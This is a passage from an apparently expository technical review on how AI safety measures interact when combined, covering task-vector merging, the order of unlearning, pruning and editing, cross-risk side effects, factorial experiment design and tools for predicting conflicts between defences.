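This cross term depends on both changes. If each vector alone lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1, but both together lower them by 1.6, the interaction is 0.4. At half strength, each vector would lower the log-odds by about 0.5, and the interaction would shrink to about 0.1, from 20% of the summed effects to 10%. The cross term also depends on the prompt, because H is different for each x, so two vectors that add almost exactly on one kind of prompt can interact strongly on another.

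*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes addition as relying on task vectors that occupy roughly orthogonal parts of the space of weights, meaning parts at right angles to each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that their vectors were nearly orthogonal. But orthogonality alone does not make the cross term zero. In the earlier example of multiplying 2 by 3, the two changes were exactly orthogonal because they affected different numbers, yet they interacted. According to the survey, nonlinear interactions can produce behaviour that simple addition would not predict.

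The small size of fine-tuning changes only partly explains why adding them works in practice. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested versions of their image models that kept only the first-order terms, which makes the cross term exactly zero. After merging, these simplified models were significantly less accurate than the ordinary ones, although they kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy. Real task vectors are therefore large enough for curvature to contribute to their effects. Adding them still works if the curvature mostly affects each vector's own inputs.

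### Code with safety and code with mathematics

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the cross term's effect on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, separately on mathematics, code, general instructions and safety, using 3,000 examples for each and repeating the training with three random seeds. They then added the vectors in pairs and looked at the logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For each token, the prediction without interaction is

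logit with A + logit with B − logit of the base model.

This applies the additive prediction from the two-by-two table to every token in the vocabulary. For the relative odds of any two tokens, it is the same as adding effects on the log-odds scale.

To measure the departure from this prediction, Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Their interaction ratio is

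R = (average divergence of the merged model from the prediction) / (average divergence of the merged model from the base model).

They averaged over 36 combinations of strengths, from 0.2 to 1.2 for each vector. The prediction for each combination uses the measured output of each vector alone at that strength, so curvature along a single vector does not count as interaction. They also rescaled all the vectors to the same length, since a longer vector would tend to interact more.

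| Prompts | R for code + mathematics | R for code + safety | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |

The same two merged models differ clearly on code prompts and hardly at all on mathematics prompts. Their difference on safety prompts could be due to chance. On code and instruction prompts, the code and safety changes also interacted more in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, in Llama-3.1-8B, and when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones.

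For comparison, adding a random vector to the code vector gave a ratio of 0.1% to 0.5%. Adding two code vectors from different seeds gave 9.3% on code prompts, more than code plus safety, although Zhu and colleagues had expected almost no interaction. This test resembles the sham experiment that Bliss independence fails, because it combines two versions of the same change. Adding two similar vectors also moves the model about twice as far in one direction, and curvature matters more at that distance.

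The ratio covers only the first token of the answer, and "safety" here refers to the training data. Zhu and colleagues did not measure harmful output, so a ratio of 8.5% does not mean that the merged model lost 8.5% of its protection. They also calculated ordinary interaction terms for the share of programming problems the models solved. On one test, the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6). On the other, the difference was about zero. These results are compatible with either no effect or a moderate effect on coding ability.

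### Predicting which pairs will interact

Before fine-tuning on two further tasks, summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues wrote down their prediction that pairing either new vector with safety or instructions would give a high ratio, and pairing either with mathematics would give a low one. The four pairs predicted to be high had average ratios from 9.4% to 16.6%, and the two predicted to be low had 6.1% and 8.5%, so all eight comparisons between a high pair and a low pair came out as predicted.

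This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes, because the pairs share vectors. The labels behind the predictions could be assigned in only 12 distinct ways, so a random assignment would have a one-in-twelve chance of a perfect score. Accuracy also depended on the prompt, which the averages don't show. The predictions were right in every comparison on instructions, safety and summarisation, but in only half of those on code and three of the eight on mathematics. A developer could use such an ordering to decide which pairs to test first, but would still need to test them.

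### When the prompt format hides the interaction

Zhu and colleagues found that the wording around a prompt can matter as much as its subject. They presented 60 public code prompts in three formats. One was the template from the fine-tuning data, a fixed text that introduces an instruction and marks where the response begins. Another was Qwen models' usual chat format, which this fine-tuning had not used.

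| Format of the same prompts | R for code + safety minus R for code + mathematics |
|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 points |
| Training template | 0.3 points |
| Chat format | 12.5 points |

A developer who tested the merged model only in the training template would conclude that the two pairs were equally compatible. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the chat format would also hide the difference, but the chat format revealed it.

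Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the drop in the ratio to its denominator. The training template triggers the behaviour that the models learned in fine-tuning, so the vectors' own effects on the output were about 13 times as large with it, while the interaction did not shrink. Under the same template, the ratio rose from 0.3% with two task vectors to 82% with six, so a low ratio for a pair is weak evidence about a larger merge. The developer should report the absolute interaction as well as the ratio, and test the formats in which people will actually use the model.

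The same study gives evidence that interaction does not cause every failed merge. Zhu removed the whole cross term from the activations of collapsed merged models while they ran, and this repaired almost none of the damage. The harm came from the separate effects of the vectors, which had pushed the models too far from their original weights. In such cases, adding the separate effects together also predicts failure.

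### Additive logits and non-additive scores

A developer can also generate text directly from the additive prediction by keeping the fine-tuned models separate and combining their logits for every token. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves that this combines skills correctly if, at each point in the text, at most one of the fine-tuned models differs from the base model. The other models' contributions then cancel. A refusal model that changed only the opening words of an answer and a coding model that changed only the code would meet this condition. They would fail it if the coding model also became more likely to open with "Sure", because both models would then differ from the base model in the opening words.

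Kumar and colleagues tried the method on two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, one for mathematics and one for coding. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests and two coding tests, along with the additive prediction.

| Test | Base | Mathematics model | Coding model | Additive prediction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
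| MATH | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 34.1 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 37.0 | 39.4 |

The logits add exactly by construction, but the scores do not. On GSM8K, the coding model scores no lower than the base model, whose score was already close to zero, but adding it to the mathematics model lowers that model's score by 9 points. The smaller gaps on the other tests may be due to chance. Harmful-output rates are also scores for whole answers, so two safety measures could pass a test of additive logits and still interact when their effects are measured in percentage points. Kumar and colleagues also combined more than two fine-tuned models, and the quality of the text fell sharply because the combination handled the end of an answer badly.

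### Why order matters in training

Adding A and then B gives the same weights as adding B and then A. Training usually does not, because the second round starts from weights that the first has already changed. A single training step for each goal is enough to show the difference. Let g_A and g_B be the slopes of the two training losses at the base weights, H_A and H_B their curvatures, and η the step size. To second order, the final weights are

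A first: θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B first: θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.

Only the last terms differ. Like the cross term, they shrink with the square of the size of the changes, so the order of training hardly matters when the updates are very small. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the difference can become large, as it did when Lu and colleagues trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders.

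Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied order across 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a finished model:

- Knowledge editing changes the model's answer to particular factual questions.
- Unlearning tries to remove its knowledge of a subject.
- Compression makes the model need less memory or computation, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation).

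Compression generally made the other two less effective. One pair from their results is RMU and Wanda. RMU is the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford compared with data filtering, and Wanda is a pruning method that here removed a quarter of the weights of Llama-3 8B. The dangerous-knowledge score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological and cyber threats, where guessing gives 25%.

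| System | Dangerous knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58% | 62% |
| Unlearning alone | 29% | 57% |
| Pruning alone | 56% | 61% |
| Unlearning, then pruning | 28.5% | 55.6% |
| Pruning, then unlearning | 31.9% | 57.1% |

The additive prediction for dangerous knowledge is 29 + 56 − 58 = 27%. The interaction term is +1.5 points when unlearning comes first and +4.9 points when pruning comes first. Repeated unlearning runs varied by only about half a point, so the difference between the orders is probably real. But the order that removes more dangerous knowledge also removes more general knowledge, so the developer is partly choosing between two points on the same trade-off.

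For knowledge editing, the reverse order, pruning before editing, was often better. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited facts by fine-tuning, 99% of the edits succeeded. Pruning 45% of the weights afterwards with SparseGPT reduced this to 64%, but 96% succeeded when pruning came first. A plausible reason is that pruning damages the weights that store an existing edit, while an edit made after pruning can use the weights that remain.

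The choice of method can matter even more than the order. When editing was combined with RMU, reversing the order changed the success of the edits by at most 1 point. Gradient difference is an unlearning method that trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving its predictions on other text. When editing was combined with this method, reversing the order changed the success of the edits by 40 to 67 points. RMU and the main editing method, MEMIT, normally change different layers of the model. They combined equally well when Kolbeinsson and colleagues made them change the same layers, so the use of different layers does not seem to explain why they combine well.

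*DNAlign* (2026) also notes that safety training often overwrites corrected facts when it follows knowledge editing. This is a remark about earlier methods rather than a new measurement, but it fits the pattern of later changes damaging earlier ones.

### Three changes in six orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested all six orders of RMU (unlearning), Wanda (pruning) and MEMIT (editing). In the base version of Llama-3 8B, the order suggested by the results for pairs, which is unlearning, then pruning, then editing, had the lowest rate of successful edits, 93.0%. The two orders that began with editing both reached 99.5%. They also had the lowest scores for dangerous knowledge, 27.6% and 28.0%.

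The 70% edit success rate when Wanda followed MEMIT may be unusual. The opposite order gave 95%. Applying RMU after MEMIT and Wanda gave 99.5%, though unlearning has no obvious way to repair an edited fact. Pruning 35% of the weights instead of 25% also left more of the edits intact (85%). In two other models, Mistral and Yi, the order of MEMIT and Wanda made a difference of at most 1 point.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend compressing first, unlearning next and editing last, because that order best balanced the scores. It gave the highest general-knowledge score, 56.4%, but left the dangerous-knowledge score at 30.8%, so a developer mainly concerned with dangerous knowledge would choose a different order. With three changes, the best order depends on the goal, and the results for pairs did not reliably predict it.

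### One change, several risks

A single change can also affect outcomes it was not meant to affect. Geneticists use the term pleiotropy for one gene influencing several traits. Pleiotropy is easy to confuse with epistasis because both can make a safety measure have unexpected effects.

| | Number of changes | Number of outcomes | Systems to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiotropy | One | Two or more | Two |
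| Epistasis | Two or more | One | At least four |

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 defended models with their undefended versions. Each defence targeted safety, fairness or privacy, and the researchers measured its effects on the other two. They call these effects "cross-risk interactions", but in genetic terms the effects are pleiotropy, because each comparison involves one defence and several risks. The study therefore cannot show whether two defences interact.

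Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The untargeted risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45. Most of the imbalance came from models that other researchers had released, where the risk rose in 41 comparisons and fell in 8. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues defended themselves, it rose in 42 and fell in 37. The tests compared five runs of each model with different random choices of words, so they show that two particular models differ, but not that training the defence again would have the same effect. Some of the significant changes were smaller than 2%.

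Other changes were large. A privacy defence called NPO raised the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3.2-1B did not refuse from 37.1% to 50.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on school mathematics with a similar number of updates lowered this share slightly, so further training alone does not explain the increase. A task vector meant to reduce bias raised the same risk by 56% in Gemma-2-2B and by 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 3% in Llama-3.2-1B. A defence's side effects, like its main effect, can therefore depend on the base model.

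*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models to stop refusing requests about safety, the models also refused requests about cybersecurity and bias less often. Refusals on different subjects seem to share some of the same internal mechanisms.

Side effects can accumulate without epistasis. In Llama-3.2-1B, one safety defence raised the leakage of private email addresses by 13.0%, and one fairness defence raised it by 15.2%. If these effects add, a model with both would leak 28.2% more than the original. A developer who tested each defence only on the risk it was meant to reduce would miss the extra leakage.

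### Neurons with opposite effects on two risks

Meng and colleagues looked for a cause of these side effects in seven selected cases. Their method works on neurons, individual units inside the model whose activations they could change.

1. For each risk, they chose a word that indicates it, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, and found the neurons with the most influence on the probability of that word.
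2. They took the neurons that appeared in the lists for both the targeted and the untargeted risk, then raised and lowered the activation of each one. In every case, between 30 and 185 neurons pushed the two risks in opposite directions.
3. They ran the defended model with these neurons reset to their activations in the base model. In the five cases where the defence had increased the untargeted risk, this reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the increase in the probability of the chosen word.

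For NPO, the probability of "Sure" was 23.8% in the base model, 30.9% after the defence and 24.1% after the reset. Resetting random neurons from the same layers had less effect. The probability of "Sure" is an imperfect proxy for the risk, because a model can begin with "Sure" and still give a harmless answer.

Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the training with these neurons' weights fixed and measured the risk itself. With 83 neurons fixed, NPO raised the share of harmful instructions not refused to 41.9%, compared with 50.2% when no neurons were fixed, and still met its privacy target. Across the five cases, fixing the neurons removed between 35% and all of the unwanted increase, and in one case the risk ended below its original level. The increase that remained in some cases suggests that the defences also cause side effects in other ways, so a developer who uses this method would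 still need to test the finished model on every risk that matters.

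## How to measure interactions and predict untested combinations

Ten safety measures, each either on or off, give 1,024 possible systems, and a developer can usually test only a few. The choice of which to test affects how much each measure seems to contribute, whether an interaction can be detected, and how well the results predict untested combinations.

### Adding measures or removing them

Many evaluations start with the bare model and add each measure on its own. Others start with the finished system and remove one measure at a time, which machine learning researchers call an ablation study. The table compares the two approaches for three invented pairs of measures, A and B.

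| Pair | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit to A when added to the bare model | Credit to A when removed from the pair | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 35 points | 0 points | +35 |
| Additive | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 5% | 17.5 points | 17.5 points | 0 |
| Complementary | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% | 0 points | 35 points | −35 |

If A and B are redundant, a developer who adds each one separately to the bare model credits each with 35 points, for a total of 70, twice what the pair removes. A developer who removes them one at a time from the finished system sees no change and credits neither, but dropping both would return the rate to 40%. If the measures are complementary, a developer would credit neither after the first test and would credit each with the pair's full effect after the second.

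A full factorial design avoids these errors by testing every combination. With two measures, adding each one alone to the baseline and removing each one from the full set covers all four combinations. The difference between a measure's effects in these two tests is the interaction term. With ten measures, the same tests require only 22 systems, and the difference for each measure equals the sum of all its interactions with the other nine, including those among three or more measures. A large difference shows that the measure interacts with at least one other, but doesn't identify which. A small difference doesn't rule out interactions, because positive and negative ones may cancel.

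### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values are a compromise between adding and removing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. A measure's Shapley value is the amount it removes when a developer adds it, averaged over every possible order of adding the measures. For two measures,

Shapley value of A = ½[(Y00 − Y10) + (Y01 − Y11)].

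In the redundant pair, A removes 35 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17.5 points. B has the same value, and the two add up to the 35 points that the pair removes. In the earlier example, refusal training and the output filter have values of 15 and 9 points, which add up to the total reduction of 24.

The step-by-step results from *Safety Pretraining* follow one of the six orders in which three measures can be added. Ten measures can be added in more than 3.6 million orders. Calculating the exact average across those orders requires the rates of all 1,024 possible combinations of measures, but a developer can estimate it from a random sample of orders.

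The Shapley method divides every interaction equally among the measures that take part in it, so a measure's value doesn't show how much benefit would be lost by removing it, which a developer often wants to know. A has a Shapley value of 17.5 points in all three pairs in the table. Yet the benefit lost by removing A from the finished system is zero in the redundant pair, 17.5 points in the additive pair and 35 points in the complementary pair. A measure's value also depends on which other measures are included. If the developer adds an exact copy of B to the redundant pair, A's value falls to 11.7 points, although A works as before. Shapley values can summarise how a system reached its current rate, but the rates themselves are a better guide to which measure to drop.

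### Writing down interactions among many measures

Writing each system as a row of numbers helps when there are more than two measures. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) describes two ways to do this for mutations, and both work for safety measures.

One way is to let x be 1 when a measure is present and 0 when it is absent. If x₁ stands for refusal training and x₂ for the output filter, the rates in the earlier example are

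rate = 30 − 18x₁ − 12x₂ + 6x₁x₂.

The first number is the bare model's rate, the next two are the effects of each measure alone, and the last is the interaction term.

The other way is to let x be +1 when a measure is present and −1 when it is absent. The same four rates are then

rate = 16.5 − 7.5x₁ − 4.5x₂ + 1.5x₁x₂.

Here 16.5 is the average of the four rates, and −7.5 and −4.5 are half the average effects of the two measures. The last coefficient is a quarter of the interaction term.

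The Walsh–Hadamard transform calculates these ±1 coefficients for any number of measures. To find the coefficient for a set of measures, the analyst multiplies each system's rate by its x values for those measures, adds the results and divides by the number of systems. For refusal training and the filter together, this gives (30 − 18 − 12 + 6)/4 = 1.5.

The two codings can give different impressions of the same data. With 0 and 1, the complementary pair has no separate effects, only an interaction of −35 points. With ±1, A, B and the interaction each have a coefficient of −8.75. Dupic and colleagues give a protein example of the same form and stress that the underlying rates are identical. The 0/1 coding suits a developer improving a particular bare model, while the ±1 coding describes average effects across all the systems. Some papers also multiply the ±1 coefficients by a power of two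 that grows with the number of measures involved, so readers should check the definition before comparing sizes.

The ±1 coefficients are more precise because each one uses the results from every system. A 0/1 interaction among three measures, calculated directly, uses only eight systems. If every rate has the same standard error, the interaction's standard error is √8, or about 2.8, times that of a single rate. Each further measure in the interaction multiplies the error by √2.

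Ten measures have 10 main effects (the average effects of single measures), 45 interactions between pairs, 120 among three measures, 210 among four and 638 among five or more. With the overall average, that makes 1,024 quantities, as many as there are systems. A model with only the overall average, main effects and pairwise interactions has 56.

### Testing a fraction of the systems

A fractional factorial design saves work by testing only a balanced selection of the systems, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart. For example, three measures give eight systems, and one balanced half consists of A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. If A and B are redundant and C does nothing, this half makes C look harmful, because the two systems with C perform worse on average than the two without it.

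| System | Rate |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5% |
| B alone | 5% |
| C alone | 40% |
| A, B and C | 5% |

The interaction between A and B makes C appear to raise the rate by 17.5 points, from an average of 5% in the two systems without C to 22.5% in the two with it. In these four systems, the ±1 value for C always equals the product of the values for A and B, so the same calculation gives both C's effect and the interaction.

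Testing a larger fraction of the possible systems avoids the most harmful confusions between effects. With five measures, a developer can choose 16 of the 32 systems so that each main effect can be confused only with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction only with a three-way one. Sengupta's experiment on five model changes used a fraction of this size. With ten measures, 128 well-chosen systems are enough to separate all the main effects and pairwise interactions from one another.

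### How many prompts an interaction needs

Interactions take more data to measure than main effects do. Suppose that the true rates are 40% with neither measure, 20% with either and 10% with both, and that the developer tests each system on n separate prompts. The variance of a measured rate p is p(1 − p)/n. The interaction term adds and subtracts four such rates, so its variance is the sum of theirs:

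(0.24 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09)/n = 0.65/n.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 2 percentage points, this gives

n = 2.8² × 0.65/0.02² ≈ 12,700

prompts for each system, or about 51,000 in all. The interaction term in this example is +10 points, and about 510 prompts per system would be enough to distinguish that from zero. The larger number is what the developer needs to tell +10 from +8 or +12.

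Detecting the average effect of one measure takes a quarter as many prompts as detecting an interaction of the same size. The average effect is half the sum of two differences, so its variance is a quarter of the interaction's 0.65/n, and about 3,200 prompts per system are enough to detect an effect of 2 points. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many prompts.

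The number of prompts needed also depends on the scale. These rates fit Bliss independence exactly. A developer needs about 3,600 prompts per system to detect a 2-point difference between the pair's observed rate and the Bliss prediction. This is fewer than the 12,700 needed for the additive prediction because errors in the other three rates affect the Bliss prediction less.

Published tests are often much smaller. Luo and Han used 100 harmful requests, as did Alotaibi and Ahmed. With 100 separate prompts per system and the rates above, the interaction term would have a standard error of 8 points, and an interaction would need to be about 23 points to have an 80% chance of detection.

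### Reusing prompts and repeating the training

Running all the systems on the same prompts reduces the error, because differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel. The developer scores a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0, calculates the interaction term for each prompt, and averages these terms.

The reduction in variance is largest for two filters that only block, in front of a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt. The interaction is then 1 for prompts in the overlap and 0 for all others. With the rates above, the overlap is 10%, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9/n, or 0.09/n, instead of 0.65/n. About 1,800 prompts, each run on all four systems, would be enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary randomly, or if an attack generates new prompts for each system.

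More prompts cannot make up for having too few trained models. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different harmful-output rates, and with one model per condition, this difference cannot be distinguished from an effect of the training. If the standard deviation of the rate across seeds is 1 point, then with one model for each of the four combinations, the interaction term has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many prompts the developer uses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction, the developer would need about eight models per combination, or 32 training runs.

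Runtime filters are easier to study because a developer can switch a filter on and off for the same trained model. If that model happens to be unusually safe, the rates with and without the filter are both lower. But to learn how a filter interacts with refusal training in general, the developer still needs several models with the training and several without it.

### An experiment with 48 configurations

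Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, ran a full factorial experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The system prompt could contain any combination of four snippets of safety instructions, two about attempts to get past the safeguards and two about malware. A classifier-based filter was off, "mild" or "strict". Abdulkadir tested each of the 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations on 50 malware prompts, 50 well-known attack prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

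The mild filter replaced an answer with a refusal if the classifier's estimated probability of harm was 0.5 or higher. The strict filter's threshold was 0.8, so it blocked less despite its name. The table gives the rates on malware prompts with the mild filter.

| | No filter | Mild filter |
|---|---|---|
| No snippets | 48% | 44% |
| All four snippets | 50% | 40% |

The interaction term is 40 − 50 − 44 + 48 = −6 points, which would mean that the snippets and the filter work better together than their separate effects would predict. But with 50 prompts per configuration, its standard error is about 14 points if the results are independent. The 95% interval runs from −34 to +22 points, so the data are compatible with strong complementary coverage, heavy overlap or no interaction. Abdulkadir reused the same prompts, which may make the true error smaller, but calculating it requires each prompt's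 result.

In the full design, averaging a snippet's interaction with the mild filter over the eight settings of the other three snippets cuts the standard error to about 5 points. The four averages range from −5.75 to +0.25 points, and none is distinguishable from zero. The filter's own effect is clearer. Across all 16 combinations of snippets, the mild filter lowers the average malware rate from 49.9% to 43.5%, a drop of 6.4 points with a standard error of about 2.5.

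Even this drop is hard to interpret, because Abdulkadir used the same classifier to filter the answers and to grade them. If the grading threshold was also 0.5, the mild filter had already replaced every answer that would count as harmful. The remaining 43.5% would then be refusals that the classifier still marked as harmful, perhaps because it reads the prompt along with the answer. The results also show signs of random variation. With no snippets, the malware rate was lower with the strict filter (38%) than with the mild one (44%), even though the strict filter blocks fewer answers.

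Abdulkadir also tried to find a good configuration without testing all 48. Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, ran 24 trials with 10 prompts from each dataset, and Abdulkadir retested the best five configurations on all 50 prompts. These five performed about as well as the best ones from the full experiment. But with 10 prompts, a rate of 45% has a standard error of 16 points, and picking the best of many noisy scores favours configurations that did well by chance. A search like this can therefore produce a shortlist without establishing which snippets work well together.

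### Predicting from main effects and pairs

A developer who has tested some combinations can use the results to predict the others.

1. Choose a scale, such as log-odds, and test a varied selection of combinations.
2. Set some of the results aside. Fit one model with only main effects to the rest, and another that also includes pairs.
3. Use both models to predict the results set aside, and compare the predictions with the measured rates.
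4. Keep the pairs only if they improve the predictions.

The third step is necessary because a model with enough terms can fit any data, including noise. A stricter check is to write down the predictions before running the tests, as Zhu and colleagues did for pairs of task vectors.

Geneticists have tested such models on far more combinations than anyone has for AI safety. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate a blue fluorescent protein from a red one. They found 260 effects and interactions distinguishable from noise, some involving as many as seven mutations. A model with these 260 terms accounted for 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98). A model limited to main effects and pairwise interactions accounted for 87%, while one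 with only 48 terms, chosen from all orders, accounted for 94%.

Because so few terms mattered, Poelwijk and colleagues could accurately predict the whole set from a random 6% to 11% of the combinations, using a method that favours models with few terms. *MoCHI* describes software that can fit such models.

In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 datasets and found that simpler models usually suffice. Their method includes an S-shaped global epistasis curve, which allows for a floor and a ceiling. The table gives the median R² for combinations they set aside.

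| Model | Main effects only | Main effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With the S-shaped curve | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Without it | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Much of what looked like interaction therefore came from the limits of the scale. Other studies also generally find that low-order effects explain much of the data. In *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences*, a model with a curve and no specific interactions explained 78% to 95% of the effects of combined mutations across datasets that included the one from Poelwijk and colleagues. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* found real interactions among up to three mutations and only noise beyond that.

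The choice of combinations to test can matter more than the number of terms. Park and colleagues also fitted models using only one reference protein and its variants with up to three mutations. The median R² for predicting variants with more mutations was below 0.2. A developer uses the same kind of design when they test the bare model, each measure alone and every pair, then extrapolate to the full set of ten. Dupic and colleagues argue that such failures occur because each term comes from a few individual measurements, whose errors accumulate, and not because of the 0/1 coding. With ordinary least squares, both codings give the same predictions from the same data. It is therefore better to test combinations of every size, especially some close to the system the developer plans to release.

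Prediction is also harder when many results are at the lower limit of measurement. Two of the datasets that Park and colleagues analysed each had 65,536 possible combinations. In one, almost none of the results were at the limits of measurement, and 99 random combinations were enough for an R² of 0.9. In the other, 99.9% of the results were at the lower limit, and reaching the same accuracy took more than 16,000 combinations. Strong safety measures can cause the same problem if nearly every combination scores 0% on the test. In that case, harder prompts would give the developer more informative results.

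Dupic and colleagues dispute the conclusion that proteins are simple. In their simulations, three-way interactions were as large in total as the main effects, yet including them barely improved R². They also argue that many results at the floor can be a sign of real interactions, for example when a protein works only if several mutations are present together. A curve fitted to such data could hide them. The safety equivalent would be measures that protect only when all are in place, as with complementary coverage.

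R² averages over many combinations, so a model with a high R² can still be far off for the one system a developer releases. The developer should also check the largest errors in percentage points. Park and colleagues suggest that interactions among many mutations may have been rare because the experiments left most of each protein unchanged. A developer who combines data filtering, refusal training and runtime filters changes a larger share of the system, so the high accuracy of the protein models may not carry over.

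### Predicting conflicts from how defences work

Researchers can make some predictions without testing the combination. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a set of questions called Def\Con for predicting whether one defence will undermine another. The defences protect against different risks, such as model theft, tampering with training data or leaks of personal information.

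1. Do both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training)?
2. If so, does the later one change the whole model or dataset? Def\Con predicts a conflict if it does, because the change may overwrite the earlier defence, and no conflict otherwise.
3. If they act at different stages, does the earlier one rely on a weakness in the model? If not, Def\Con predicts no conflict.
4. If it does, does the later defence remove that weakness? Def\Con predicts a conflict only if the answer is yes.

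For example, an owner can mark a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output, and later use the backdoor to prove ownership. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately misleading inputs, tends to suppress backdoors. Def\Con therefore predicts that marking a model this way conflicts with adversarial training, as earlier experiments had found.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, which predicts that two defences work well together whenever they act at different stages. On eight pairs from earlier research, Def\Con predicted seven correctly and the simpler rule predicted four. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90% for Def\Con and 40% for the simpler rule. On 30 new pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves, it was 86% and 36%. The new pairs are the better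 test, because Duddu and colleagues had refined the questions using the earlier research.

A conflict in this sense can occur without an interaction. Adding a second defence may worsen the result on the first defence's risk because it makes the first defence less effective, which is an interaction, or because it increases that risk by itself, which is pleiotropy. Ruling out pleiotropy requires testing the second defence alone on the same risk.

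Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) used *Landseer*, a system that runs combinations of defences automatically, to test more than 700 combinations of 11 defences on an image classifier. Their results provide an independent check on Def\Con for 11 pairs that Duddu and colleagues had also assessed. Def\Con gives the right answer for all five pairs that Sharma and colleagues found compatible, but for only two of the six that they found in conflict, a balanced accuracy of 67%. One of the four missed conflicts had already appeared in Duddu and colleagues' own experiments.

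The two studies used different datasets and sometimes different versions of a defence, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues also counted a conflict whenever a result worsened by more than 2%, but they report that results typically vary by 3% between runs, so some of their conflicts may be noise.

Sharma and colleagues also found a three-way interaction that no check of pairs could detect. One defence removes outliers from the training data, and another adds a watermark to it. When only these two were combined, their order made no difference. With adversarial training added, the watermark worked better if the outliers were removed first. Def\Con checks larger sets two defences at a time, so it would miss a conflict that arises only among three.

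*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library with attacks, defences and metrics for eight risks in a common format. The library is mainly meant to measure how one defence affects several risks, but a developer could also use it to build and test combinations.

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, rather than language models that write answers. Duddu et al. and Sharma et al. tested image classifiers. Waheed et al. included a Llama model with three billion parameters but used it to classify text. None of these experiments measured a harmful-output rate.

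Def\Con's questions may also need changes before they suit language models. Under them, any later change to a finished model's weights counts as a threat to earlier changes. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments, this held for pruning after knowledge editing but not for combining RMU with MEMIT. For now, a developer could use such questions to choose which combinations to test first.
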